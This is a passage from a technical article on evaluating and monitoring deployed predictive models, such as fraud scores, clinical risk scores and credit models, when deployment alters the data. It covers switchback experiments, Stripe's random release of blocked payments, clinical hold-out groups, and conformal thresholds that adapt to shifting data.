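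The number of regions limits how convincing the result can be, however many payments each one handles. If two of four regions get the model first, there are six ways to choose the pair, so the two early regions would show the largest rises one time in six by chance. If six of 12 regions get it first, there are 924 ways to choose them, and the probability that those six would show the largest rises by chance falls to one in 924.

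A launch in one region can also affect neighbouring regions. If fraudsters respond by moving, fraud might fall from 100 cases to 60 in one region and rise from 100 to 140 in the next. The difference between the regions is then 80 cases, although the total has not changed. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) splits the total effect into the effect of a place's own launch and the effect of launches nearby. It applies the method to community health centres in American counties, using as a comparison group only counties that never had a centre and were more than 75 miles from one. Deaths fell, and centres in neighbouring counties accounted for part of the fall. Because the centres were not assigned at random, this result depends on assumptions about how mortality would have changed without them. A bank could also leave a gap between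 its early regions and the ones it compares them with, but that doesn't help against fraudsters who work nationwide.

### Switching a whole region on and off

An operator with only one region, or a few very different ones, can run a switchback experiment. The operator repeatedly turns the model on and off for a whole region and compares the periods with the model on to those with it off. Because the switch applies to everyone in the region at once, the comparison can include effects that people have on one another.

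The main difficulty is carryover, because people keep responding to the previous setting after a switch. Suppose a quarter of the data catches up with the current setting each week, as in the earlier example of a slow response. If the operator switches every week, the data move only a little toward each setting before the next switch, and the measured difference is only 14% of the full effect. If the operator uses 12-week periods and discards the first eight weeks of each, the measured difference rises to 90%. But one on-off cycle then takes almost six months, and much else may change in that time.

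*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses this remedy of discarding data after each switch. It proves that if no data is discarded, carryover can make the error shrink only with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long, compared with four times if there were no carryover. The operator first needs to know how long carryover lasts, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) suggests running a series of switchback experiments designed to measure this.

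A regular schedule can also coincide with another cycle. If a bank uses its new model in odd weeks and many customers get paid every second week, payday spending will look like an effect of the model. CheckerBoard's regular swaps have the same weakness. Randomizing the order of the periods makes such a coincidence unlikely, although *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) shows that periodic patterns and other changes made at the same time can still affect how well the experiment performs.

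Switching a model on and off doesn't work if its effects are permanent. People who had used X's algorithmic feed apparently kept following the accounts it had led them to after they returned to the chronological feed. If an operator alternated between the two feeds, the algorithm's effects would soon carry over into the chronological periods, and the measured difference would be too small. A staggered launch is safer in that case because the regions still waiting for the model have never had it.

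## Measuring with cases the model is not allowed to decide

An operator can leave a model running everywhere and exempt a small random share of cases from its decisions, which sacrifices less of the model's benefit than switching it off for a whole region. For example, a bank can let through some payments that its model would have blocked, or a hospital can hide some patients' risk scores from their clinicians. The operator can then use the outcomes of those cases to measure the model's accuracy and train the next model.

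### The retrained model at Stripe

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and gives each payment a fraud score. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes what happened when the company retrained its fraud model. At the end of 2013, Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September and tested it on October's. It left out November and December because cardholders can take two months to notice and dispute fraud. The test went well, so Stripe began blocking every payment with a score above 50.

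A year later Stripe repeated the exercise with data from 2014, using the same features and algorithm. The new model did much worse in the October test and again in production. The old model had been blocking payments all year, and a blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so most of the fraud that the old model recognised was missing from the new data. People often guess that fraudsters had adapted, and Manapat agrees that they do, but he says this was not the reason for such a dramatic change.

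If the old model blocked 90% of fraud, the new one had only a tenth of the fraud examples to train on. It was also tested on harder cases, because the old model had classified the remaining frauds as legitimate. Once the new model replaces the old one, it may let the easier frauds through. In the summary of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat warns that a model trained this way will be biased towards the fraud its predecessor missed.

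Manapat gives no figures for the decline and doesn't explain how Stripe ruled out adaptation as the main cause. But blocking would have made the new model look worse even if no fraudster had changed tactics.

### Releasing 5% of blocked payments

Stripe's remedy was random release. In its simplest form, each payment with a score above 50 has a 5% chance of going through anyway. Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures for a million payments:

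| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Fraud among those observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 are fraudulent, so the model's precision is 80%. Calculating recall, the share of all fraud that the model catches, requires weighting the released payments. Each one represents 20 payments that scored above 50, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50 gives a total of about 90,000, so recall is about 89%. Without the weighting, an analyst would count 4,000 frauds above 50 and 10,000 below it, and put recall at 29%.

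Stripe weights payments the same way when it trains the next model. The training data includes every payment that went through, with each released payment counted 20 times, and excludes the payments that Stripe blocked.

The cost is the fraud that the company knowingly allows. If these were one month's payments and the average fraud cost $100, releasing 5,000 of them would cost $400,000. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month instead. That would cover 100 frauds, so Stripe could release about 125 payments, or one in 800 of those above the line. The margin of error on the 80% precision would then grow from about 1 percentage point either way to 7, so a monitor that relied on the smaller sample could easily miss a fall to 75%.

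Deciding separately whether to release each payment would also be a mistake, because a fraudster whose card is declined often tries again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being released, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The error calculation also requires independent attempts, and these are not. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking a customer's whole payment session together.

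Businesses that use a fraud service but don't control its releases can't do this calculation. According to Stripe's documentation, rules for letting payments through are harder for them to evaluate than other rules, because they can't know which blocked charges would have proved fraudulent.

### Release rates that fall with the score

Releasing 5% of blocked payments at every score uses much of the budget on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe learns more from a payment that scores 51, where the model is unsure, than from one that scores 100. It therefore releases payments just above the blocking threshold most often and the highest-scoring ones perhaps once in 1,000 or 10,000 times.

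The payments then need different weights. Under inverse propensity weighting, a payment that had probability $p_i$ of going through counts as $1/p_i$ payments. It appears in the records only a fraction $p_i$ of the time, so on average it counts once. If $y_i$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimated precision is

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i},$$

where both sums cover the observed payments that score above the blocking line. The method needs a record of each payment's probability, and it fails for any score at which that probability is zero, because no observed payment then stands for the blocked ones.

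Manapat works through a tiny example with four observed payments:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

The payments scoring above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. Fraud across all scores has a total weight of 6, so recall is 83%. Stripe can use the same records to evaluate other rules. If it blocked everything above 40, precision would be 60% and recall 100%. If it blocked only payments above 62, precision would be 100% and recall would stay at 83%. Stripe can also rescore the payments with a new model and repeat the calculation, so it can test any number of candidates on one set of releases, whereas an ordinary trial compares two.

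Four payments are far too few for a real estimate. Manapat suggests bootstrapping to find the margin of error on a large sample. The analyst draws payments at random from the records, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times, recalculating precision each time, to see how widely the results vary.

Very low release rates make a monitor's estimates unstable. When Stripe first charted precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures fluctuated sharply. Suppose the weighted records show 20,000 frauds caught and 5,000 missed, for a recall of 80%. Stripe then releases a payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of going through, and it proves fraudulent. That payment counts as 10,000, so the estimate of caught fraud rises to 30,000 and recall to 86%. Ninety days later the payment leaves the window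 and recall drops back to 80%, which looks like a sudden deterioration. If the operator keeps the release rate at 1% or higher, no payment can count for more than 100, but more payments that are almost certainly fraudulent get through.

### Random checks by insurers and fraud analysts

Insurers learn about fraud by investigating claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) argues that the usual practice of investigating only the highest-scoring claims can leave an insurer permanently wrong about which claims are likely to be fraudulent.

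Suppose 10% of motor claims and 20% of theft claims are fraudulent. In a small early sample, the insurer happens to find fraud in 10% of motor claims and 5% of theft claims. It then investigates only motor claims, so it confirms the 10% and never discovers its mistake about theft. Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk of fraud. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, a third of investigations would initially go to theft claims, and the results would correct the theft estimate.

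In simulations, the random rule appeared to learn the true risks, while the usual rule could fail to. The researchers only conjecture the general conditions under which a rule succeeds. They also assume that the relation between a claim's features and its risk stays fixed, but fraudsters would change it by adapting.

They prove that an insurer can fit a model to the investigated claims without weights, as if it had chosen the claims at random, provided that the choice depends only on past records and the model has the right mathematical form. The insurer still needs weights to estimate the fraud rate among all claims directly from the investigated ones, because it has investigated risky claims more often.

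Even random checks measure only past performance, because outcomes take time to arrive. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) considers a firm that lets a model approve or block some payments automatically and sends the rest to analysts, who also audit a random share of the automated decisions. Deng proves that the resulting record cannot guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast risk changes. The labels received so far could be the same whether today's automated decisions are all right or all wrong.

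The firm therefore has to state in advance how much the error rate might rise each day after an audit. Suppose it accepts an error rate of up to 2%, its audits are on average 60 days old, and it allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day. The total allowance is 0.6 points, so the firm has to show from its audits that the past rate was below 1.4%. For a single test at 95% confidence, that takes 213 audits without an error, compared with 149 with no allowance for a rise. Deng's full method requires more audits because it tests many score ranges repeatedly.

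On three public datasets with simulated audits, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, assuming no change in risk since the audits. Analysts still had to handle 24% to 46% of cases, including audits of automated decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many used up the time automation was meant to save. A firm cannot use the audits to check its allowance for changes in risk, so if it underestimates how fast fraudsters adapt, it will trust its model for too long.

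### Hold-out groups in medicine

A hospital can withhold the model's predictions from clinicians for a random set of patients, called a hold-out group. It can't leave patients untreated the way a bank lets payments through, so patients in this group can still get any treatment that others get. The hospital then retrains the model on this group alone, which avoids the bias that arises when treatment prevents the predicted outcomes.

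Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be. A small group produces an inaccurate model for everyone else, while a large one leaves many patients without the benefit of a score. If the hospital holds out $n$ of $N$ patients, the total cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

Here $k_1$ is the expected loss for a patient without a score, such as the chance of falling ill, and $k_2(n)$ is the expected loss for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on $n$ people. The holdout set is the best size when holding out one more patient raises that patient's expected loss by as much as the improved model lowers the total for everyone else.

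Suppose that, compared with a perfect score, having no score adds 0.01 expected cases of illness per patient, and a score from a model trained on a hold-out group of $n$ people adds $10/n$. With 100,000 patients, a hold-out group of 10,000 adds the fewest cases, 100 in the group itself and 90 among the other patients. A group of 5,000 would add 240 cases in total and one of 15,000 would add about 207, so it is safer to choose a group that is slightly too large than one that is slightly too small. The best size grows with the square root of the population. With 400,000 patients it would be 20,000, or 5% of the population instead of 10%.

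Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors prescribe it only to women with a high enough chance of the condition. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best hold-out group was 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313. The two sizes led to almost the same expected number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the best value. The researchers did not have the original patient records, so they used synthetic ones to estimate how accuracy improves with more data.

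### The ethical objection and the replies

A doctor is supposed to use whatever might help the patient, but a hold-out group deliberately withholds the model's score from patients it might help. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) accept in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a random hold-out group may break the duty to benefit the individual patient. Such a group also strains the duty to be truthful, because a patient who doesn't know about it would reasonably expect to receive a score.

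Their main reply is that a score without a hold-out group may become less accurate for everyone. Drift will make the score stale if the hospital never updates it, but a score updated on treated patients may underestimate the risk of the people who most need help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have a hold-out group.

Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them might work poorly for groups that rarely volunteer. Consent also does not justify exposing someone to serious harm. Holding out whole hospitals chosen at random is another option, which gives every patient in a hospital the same standard of care but lets standards differ between hospitals.

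Randomised trials are acceptable partly because doctors do not yet know which treatment is better. That defence is not available here, because a hospital with an established score believes that the score helps. Chislett and colleagues reply that the hospital withholds the score to keep it accurate rather than to gain knowledge. That reply will not persuade someone who objects to using one patient for another's benefit. It also depends on the lack of a good alternative, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of recording how a score influenced each treatment.

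Whether a hold-out group is ethical depends on the setting. SPARRA predicts a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. General practitioners see the scores but also consider many other factors, and they have time to act later. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be defensible there. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient whose alert is withheld could die within hours, and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. The researchers call a hold-out group in that setting a gross violation of research ethics. Yet inaccurate scores also do the most harm in such settings.

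### Monitoring without a hold-out group

A hospital that can't withhold scores may still be able to monitor its model by comparing patients who received different treatments. The simplest approach looks only at patients who received no extra treatment, since treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, so the model's average accuracy among them is misleading. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hospital can instead follow, over time, how often untreated patients with the same predicted risk fall ill. Treatment changes how many untreated patients there are at each level of risk, but need not change how often those patients fall ill.

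This works under either of two assumptions. One is that clinicians choose treatments based only on the prediction, other recorded information, and factors unrelated to the outcome. The other is that any bias from unrecorded factors stays constant. Suppose 40% of all patients with a certain score would return to hospital if untreated, but only 30% of those who actually go untreated do, because clinicians treat the frailest. If the rate among untreated patients rises to 35%, the hospital can infer that the rate for all patients if untreated has risen from 40% to 45%, provided the 10-point gap has not changed.

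Clinicians might change that gap if they noticed the model getting worse and began to rely more on their own judgement. In one simulation, when they did this just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. Too much trust in the model is also a problem, because if clinicians treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few untreated high-risk patients are left to monitor. Detection then became much slower when the deterioration was greatest among high-risk patients, but not when it was equally large among low-risk patients.

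The researchers also tested the method on past records from a hospital in San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, then monitored it from December 2019. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and triggered an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm is plausible, but the researchers had set the chance of a false alarm at 20%. Clinicians never saw the model's predictions, so the test does not show how well the method works when there is feedback from predictions influencing care.

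### Three things a monitor could check

In their later paper on hospital readmissions, Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for a model that predicts a patient's risk both with and without a follow-up appointment. The first checks whether enough of the model's high-risk and low-risk predictions are correct on average. The second checks this within chosen subgroups of patients. The third checks whether predictions are overconfident in any subgroup, such as a predicted risk of 90% for people whose true risk is 70%.

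For each criterion, the hospital can use ordinary records or randomise who gets an appointment. The probabilities can be unequal, so that most patients still get the option the model recommends. All the methods use a version of the CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit.

The first two criteria need inverse propensity weights. Suppose that 75% of high-risk predictions should be correct, and each patient has a 25% chance of an appointment. To check the predictions for patients with appointments, the chart adds 0.75 for every high-risk patient and subtracts 4, the inverse of 25%, for each one who had an appointment and was readmitted. If 75% of the predictions are correct, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If only 65% are correct, the sum rises by an average of 0.1 per high-risk patient. That trend is hard to see among steps of +0.75 and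 −3.25, and rarer treatments make the downward steps larger.

The check for overconfidence avoids this because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment that the patient actually received. For a predicted risk of 70%, the chart rises by 0.7 if the patient stays out of hospital and falls by 0.3 if the patient returns, less a small tolerance in both cases. The assumptions differ too:

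| Criterion | Data | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average or subgroup accuracy | Randomised | Every patient could receive either treatment |
| Average or subgroup accuracy | Ordinary records | Every patient could receive either treatment, and no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome |
| Overconfidence | Randomised | No further assumption |
| Overconfidence | Ordinary records | No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome |

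To apply the first two criteria to ordinary records, the hospital also needs a period after launch to estimate how likely each kind of patient is to be treated. The requirement that every patient could receive either treatment is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then follow the model closely.

Feng and colleagues tested the methods on simulated patients whose risks changed suddenly at time 500. They set the alarm limits so that the chance of any false alarm over 4,000 time steps was 10%. They used 12 settings, which varied the size of the change, which patients it affected, and whether it applied to patients with or without appointments.

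A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but partly because its measure of accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when the change was small or confined to a few patients.

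Randomising helped only in some settings. It gave more patients a follow-up appointment, which was the less common option. This sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because there were fewer of those patients to observe. It made little difference to the overconfidence check. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence in ordinary records would be a reasonable choice for this model, which would mean the hospital didn't have to run an experiment.

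That conclusion depends on having recorded everything relevant to treatment, which a hospital can't verify from its own data. The simulation guaranteed that everything relevant was recorded, and assumed that the hospital knew the treatment probabilities almost perfectly. An alarm from the overconfidence check is also harder to interpret, since it may mean that the model was poorly calibrated for a small group from the start.

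### What a held-back group cannot restore

The 90,000 frauds in the example are an estimate of the fraud that people attempt while the detector is running. Manapat describes the weighted records more broadly, as an estimate of what payments would look like if Stripe blocked nothing. But the people behind the released payments chose their tactics while Stripe was blocking most fraud. If it stopped blocking altogether, more criminals would probably attempt fraud, and some would return to methods they had abandoned.

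The model can affect held-out patients too, because clinicians who see scores for most of their patients may learn which features raise the score and apply that knowledge to the rest. If this lowers the held-out patients' readmission rate from 40% to 34%, a model retrained on them will predict 34%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this a minor problem if the clinicians' new habits last, because 34% is then the true risk under normal care without a score. If the habits would fade without the model, the hospital can assign separate clinicians to the held-out patients. Neither accepting the 34% nor separating the clinicians recovers the 40% rate from before the launch.

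A held-out group can also be worse off than it would have been without the model. If a clinic has 80 follow-up appointments and gives nearly all of them to patients with high scores, held-out patients may lose appointments they would otherwise have had. Their readmission rate then rises, so the model appears to help the other patients more than it does.

Comparing held-back cases with the rest cannot reveal a response by the whole population, so the operator also has to follow the held-back group over time. If 40% of released payments with scores between 50 and 60 are fraudulent in the week after launch and 25% are a year later, the mix of people making such payments has changed, though the model may not be the cause. This comparison requires releases to begin on the day of the launch, before people have had time to respond. Manapat advises operators to plan how they will evaluate and update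 a model before they first deploy it, as do Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues.

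## Setting alarm thresholds when the data respond to them

Randomly released cases let an operator see what happened, but the operator must still decide how large an error should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past errors and guarantees a false-alarm rate, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Deploying a model can make new cases differ, so researchers have looked for thresholds that stay valid when the data respond to the model or to the threshold itself.

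### Calibrating with ten past errors

Suppose a shop uses a model to forecast daily sales. Its last ten forecasts, all for days outside the training data, missed by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 17 and 23 units. The shop wants a range around tomorrow's forecast that has at least an 80% chance of containing the actual sales. Split conformal calibration extends the range on each side of the forecast by the ninth-smallest error, 17. If the forecast is 100, the range is 83 to 117, and the shop's monitor raises an alarm if sales fall outside it.

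The choice of the ninth error comes from a counting argument. If nothing has changed, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any place when the shop ranks it by size with the other ten. It is within the range if it takes one of the first nine places, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. This holds even if the model is poor or the errors don't follow a bell curve, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the eleven is equally likely.

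In general, with $n$ past errors and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the error at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, counting up from the smallest. For 90% coverage the shop would use the tenth error, 23. For 95% it would need an eleventh, which it doesn't have, so it would have to collect more errors, for at least 19 in total. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99. The bank used the same rule when it set its threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 baseline scores.

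The 82% is an average over all the sets of ten errors the shop might have collected. For the set it actually collected, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 61% to 96%, and only more data would narrow that range.

Now suppose the shop publishes its forecasts. Customers start to avoid the days it expects to be busy, and every error grows by 5 units. An error now exceeds the alarm threshold of 17 whenever it would previously have exceeded 12, so about 30% of days trigger an alarm instead of 18%. The counting argument fails because the new error comes from a different process from the other ten. With a thousand errors from before the change, the shop could set the threshold more precisely, but only for the old conditions.

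### How much coverage a shift can cost

Mahrous and Di Pietro give a limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If an operator calibrates on data from a distribution $P$ and new cases come from $Q$, then

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Under $P$, the new outcome falls inside the range with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The probability of any event differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most their total variation distance, so under $Q$ the outcome falls inside the range with probability at least $1-\alpha$ minus that distance.

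The bound can be very loose, because it must hold even for the event whose probability changes most. When the bank's honest customers adjusted to its model, their average score rose by half a standard deviation, which corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.20. The bound therefore allows the false-alarm rate to rise from 1% to 21%, but the rate rose only to 3.4%.

A launch can raise a monitor's false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the data before and after it. This bound is more informative when the launch affects few cases. If at most 3% of customers change their behaviour, the distance is at most 0.03, so a false-alarm rate of 1% can rise to at most 4%, however those customers behave. An operator can calculate this before the launch. After the launch, anyone with enough new data to estimate the distance could usually recalibrate the threshold on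 those data instead.

### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold follow the data. The operator keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target $\alpha$, and uses it to choose the threshold for the next case. After each outcome, the operator updates it:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

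Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, every miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and every hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays level only when 10% of outcomes are misses.

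The working rate cannot run away. If it falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next result is a hit and the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty and the next result is a miss. Because the total movement is limited, the rises and falls must nearly cancel over a long period. Gibbs and Candès show that after $T$ outcomes, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

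$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, including one that responds to the threshold. But with the values above, the limit is $181/T$, so after 1,000 outcomes the miss rate could still be 18 percentage points from its target. Guaranteeing that the rate is within one point takes 18,100 outcomes.

A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Suppose customers respond to a launch, so the working rate has to fall from 10% to 2% to keep the true miss rate at 10%. If the miss rate varies linearly with the working rate between those two values, a step size of 0.005 takes about 240 outcomes to make 95% of the adjustment, and a step size of 0.05 takes about 22. But at the larger step size, a single miss pushes the working rate from 2% to below zero, and the next five ranges include every possible outcome.

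In tests the method did much better than its worst-case limit. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 shares, and the miss rate over two-year windows stayed about as close to 10% as chance allows. With a fixed working rate, the miss rate strayed much further for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 American presidential election with about 3,000 counties reporting in order of time zone. Coverage with a fixed rate dropped sharply whenever a new time zone began to report, while coverage with the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

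Those forecasts did not influence the events they predicted. The results also depended on the choice of score. Coverage fluctuated much more when Gibbs and Candès measured errors in volatility in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted level.

### What a long-run average leaves out

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. A system that repeatedly gave nine unlimited ranges followed by an empty one would have exactly 90% coverage but be useless. More realistically, a hospital's model could miss half of all outcomes for a month after a change in treatment, then offset those misses with needlessly wide ranges over the following year.

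The guarantee can even be harmful for a monitor, because the method forces the alarm rate back to its target whatever caused the alarms. If the bank applied the method to the scores of all its payments, the thresholds would adjust to a fraud ring just as they did under weekly recalibration in the earlier example. The working rate would still show the change if the bank kept computing thresholds from its original baseline. It would have to fall from 1% to about 0.006% to bring alarms back to 1% while the ring supplied 5% of payments. An operator who uses this method should therefore chart the working rate as well as the alarms.

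### Late and missing labels

Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that their method needs each outcome before the next prediction, but many outcomes arrive late or in batches. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) extends the method to a fixed delay. If outcomes take five days, the extended method in effect keeps five separate working rates and uses each one every fifth day, by which time the outcome from its last use has arrived.

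The long-run guarantee still holds, but its limit grows in proportion to the delay. With daily predictions, a 60-day wait for customers to dispute payments, and the earlier step size, the limit is about $10{,}900/T$. It rules nothing out until around 12,000 outcomes have arrived, which would take more than 30 years.

In practice, delayed feedback is useful only if old errors help predict new ones. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, errors 40 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.13. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.99, the correlation at 40 steps is 0.67, so feedback that old is still useful. In simulations of this kind of error, El Halabi and Brandt found that performance depended strongly on the length of the delay relative to how long the correlations lasted. The relation was weaker when large and small errors came in clusters or the process switched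 between states.

*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that delay can also make a threshold overshoot, because several predictions go out before the effect of an update is visible. If outcomes take ten days and the operator keeps a single threshold, misses from predictions made before the first correction may keep arriving for ten days after it. The operator would then repeatedly widen the range for a problem the first few corrections had already solved.

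Some outcomes never arrive because nobody has time to follow up every case. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, consider an operator who can follow only $K$ pending cases at once. Their method chooses at random which cases to follow and for how long, then uses inverse propensity weighting, as Stripe did with released payments. If the longest delay is $d$, the gap between the long-run average loss and its target shrinks in proportion to at most

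$$\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^{K/(K+1)}.$$

With a delay of up to 30 rounds and 30,000 predictions, this is 0.032 if the operator can follow one case at a time and 0.0024 if they can follow seven. Following every case would give 0.001 but could require tracking 31 at once. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are useful only for comparison.

Random follow-up works for outcomes that exist but that nobody has recorded. For blocked payments, the bank would still need random release.

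### Loosening a threshold in steps

An adaptive threshold corrects itself only after mistakes, which may be too late for a lender or a hospital. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a threshold that is certainly safe and loosening it only as far as the evidence allows.

In the main example, a model predicts each applicant's risk of falling seriously behind on a loan. The lender automatically approves anyone with a predicted risk of at most $1-\lambda$ and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then fall seriously behind. At $\lambda=1$ essentially nobody gets automatic approval, so the loss is zero. Lowering $\lambda$ approves more people but also gives risky applicants a reason to make themselves look safer.

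In each round, the lender collects $n$ cases under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and looks for the lowest new threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\hat R_n(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\;\le\;\alpha.$$

The first term is the loss that the new threshold would have caused among the cases just collected. The second, $c$, allows for sampling error, and the third guards against the applicants' response. The lender measured the loss on people who were responding to the old threshold, and they may respond differently to the new one. If their response can add at most $\gamma$ to the loss for each unit of change in $\lambda$, any $\tau\ge\gamma$ is large enough.

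Suppose the lender accepts a loss of 0.30, allows 0.03 for sampling error and sets $\tau$ to 1.4. Even if the first sample shows no loss at any threshold, the lender can lower $\lambda$ by at most $0.27/1.4$, or 0.19. It lowers $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.81 and collects new cases, which show that a threshold of 0.70 would have caused a loss of 0.11. The guard for that step is 0.154, so the total, including the allowance for sampling error, is 0.294 and the lender can lower $\lambda$ to 0.70. The steps become smaller as the measured loss approaches 0.27, and the lender stops when the next step would be smaller than a minimum chosen in advance.

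Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, the true loss stays at or below the target at every threshold the lender uses. The final loss is also no more than a chosen margin below the target, so the lender does not end up far too cautious. This guarantee is stronger than one on the long-run average loss, which would allow excessive losses early on.

### The credit-default results

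The researchers tested the method on a public credit dataset. They balanced the sample so that about 43% of people had fallen seriously behind on payments, compared with about 6% in the full data, which is why the target loss of 0.30 is so high. They then added an artificial response in which applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 whenever that was enough to get approval, without changing their actual chance of repaying. Each round used 2,000 cases, and the permitted chance of failure was 10%.

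Li and colleagues calculated from the response rule and the distribution of predicted risks that $\gamma$ was at most 1.38. With a guard above that value, the final loss stayed between 0.218 and 0.30, as the theory requires. Weaker guards often worked too. The failure rate was close to zero at $\tau=1$ and passed 10% only when $\tau$ was lowered to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2, so the real response was probably well below the calculated maximum. Stronger guards led to smaller steps and more rounds.

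A second test controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses, without balancing the sample. It needed 10,000 cases a round, because about 94% of people caused no loss and so provided little information about where to put the threshold.

### Bounding the response in advance

The researchers could calculate $\gamma$ because they had written the rule for how applicants respond. A real lender would have to estimate it from knowledge of the business before seeing any response. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is twice as high as necessary, the minimum step halves and the process may take twice as many rounds. When there are too few cases to support even small steps, the method returns the starting threshold, and the lender approves nobody automatically.

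The lender can at least check the estimate after each step. In the example above, the old data predicted a loss of 0.11 at a threshold of 0.70. If the loss after the change is 0.18, the response added 0.07 over a step of 0.11, or about 0.64 per unit, which is well below the estimate of 1.4. But a later step could provoke a stronger response if, for instance, advisers started teaching applicants how to pass, so a low result doesn't prove that the estimate is high enough.

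Time is another obstacle, because each round has to last until applicants have responded and the lender knows who repaid. If that takes 12 months, ten rounds take ten years, and the economy will have changed by then. The guarantee doesn't allow for such outside changes.

The method also needs outcomes for people the lender has not yet approved automatically, to judge looser thresholds. Every outcome was known in the dataset, but in practice the reviewers would turn some of those applicants down, so the lender would have to approve a random share of them to learn their outcomes.

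*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require a limit on people's response. It applies to systems that choose actions with known probabilities, learn from the results and then change those probabilities. The operator can reweight past results to estimate a new policy's risk, and falls back on a policy known to be safe if no new one qualifies. But Guo and colleagues assume that earlier actions don't affect which cases arrive, so the method accounts for the system's own changes but not for applicants who learn to look safer. Their guarantee is also only approximate until the system has collected a lot of data.
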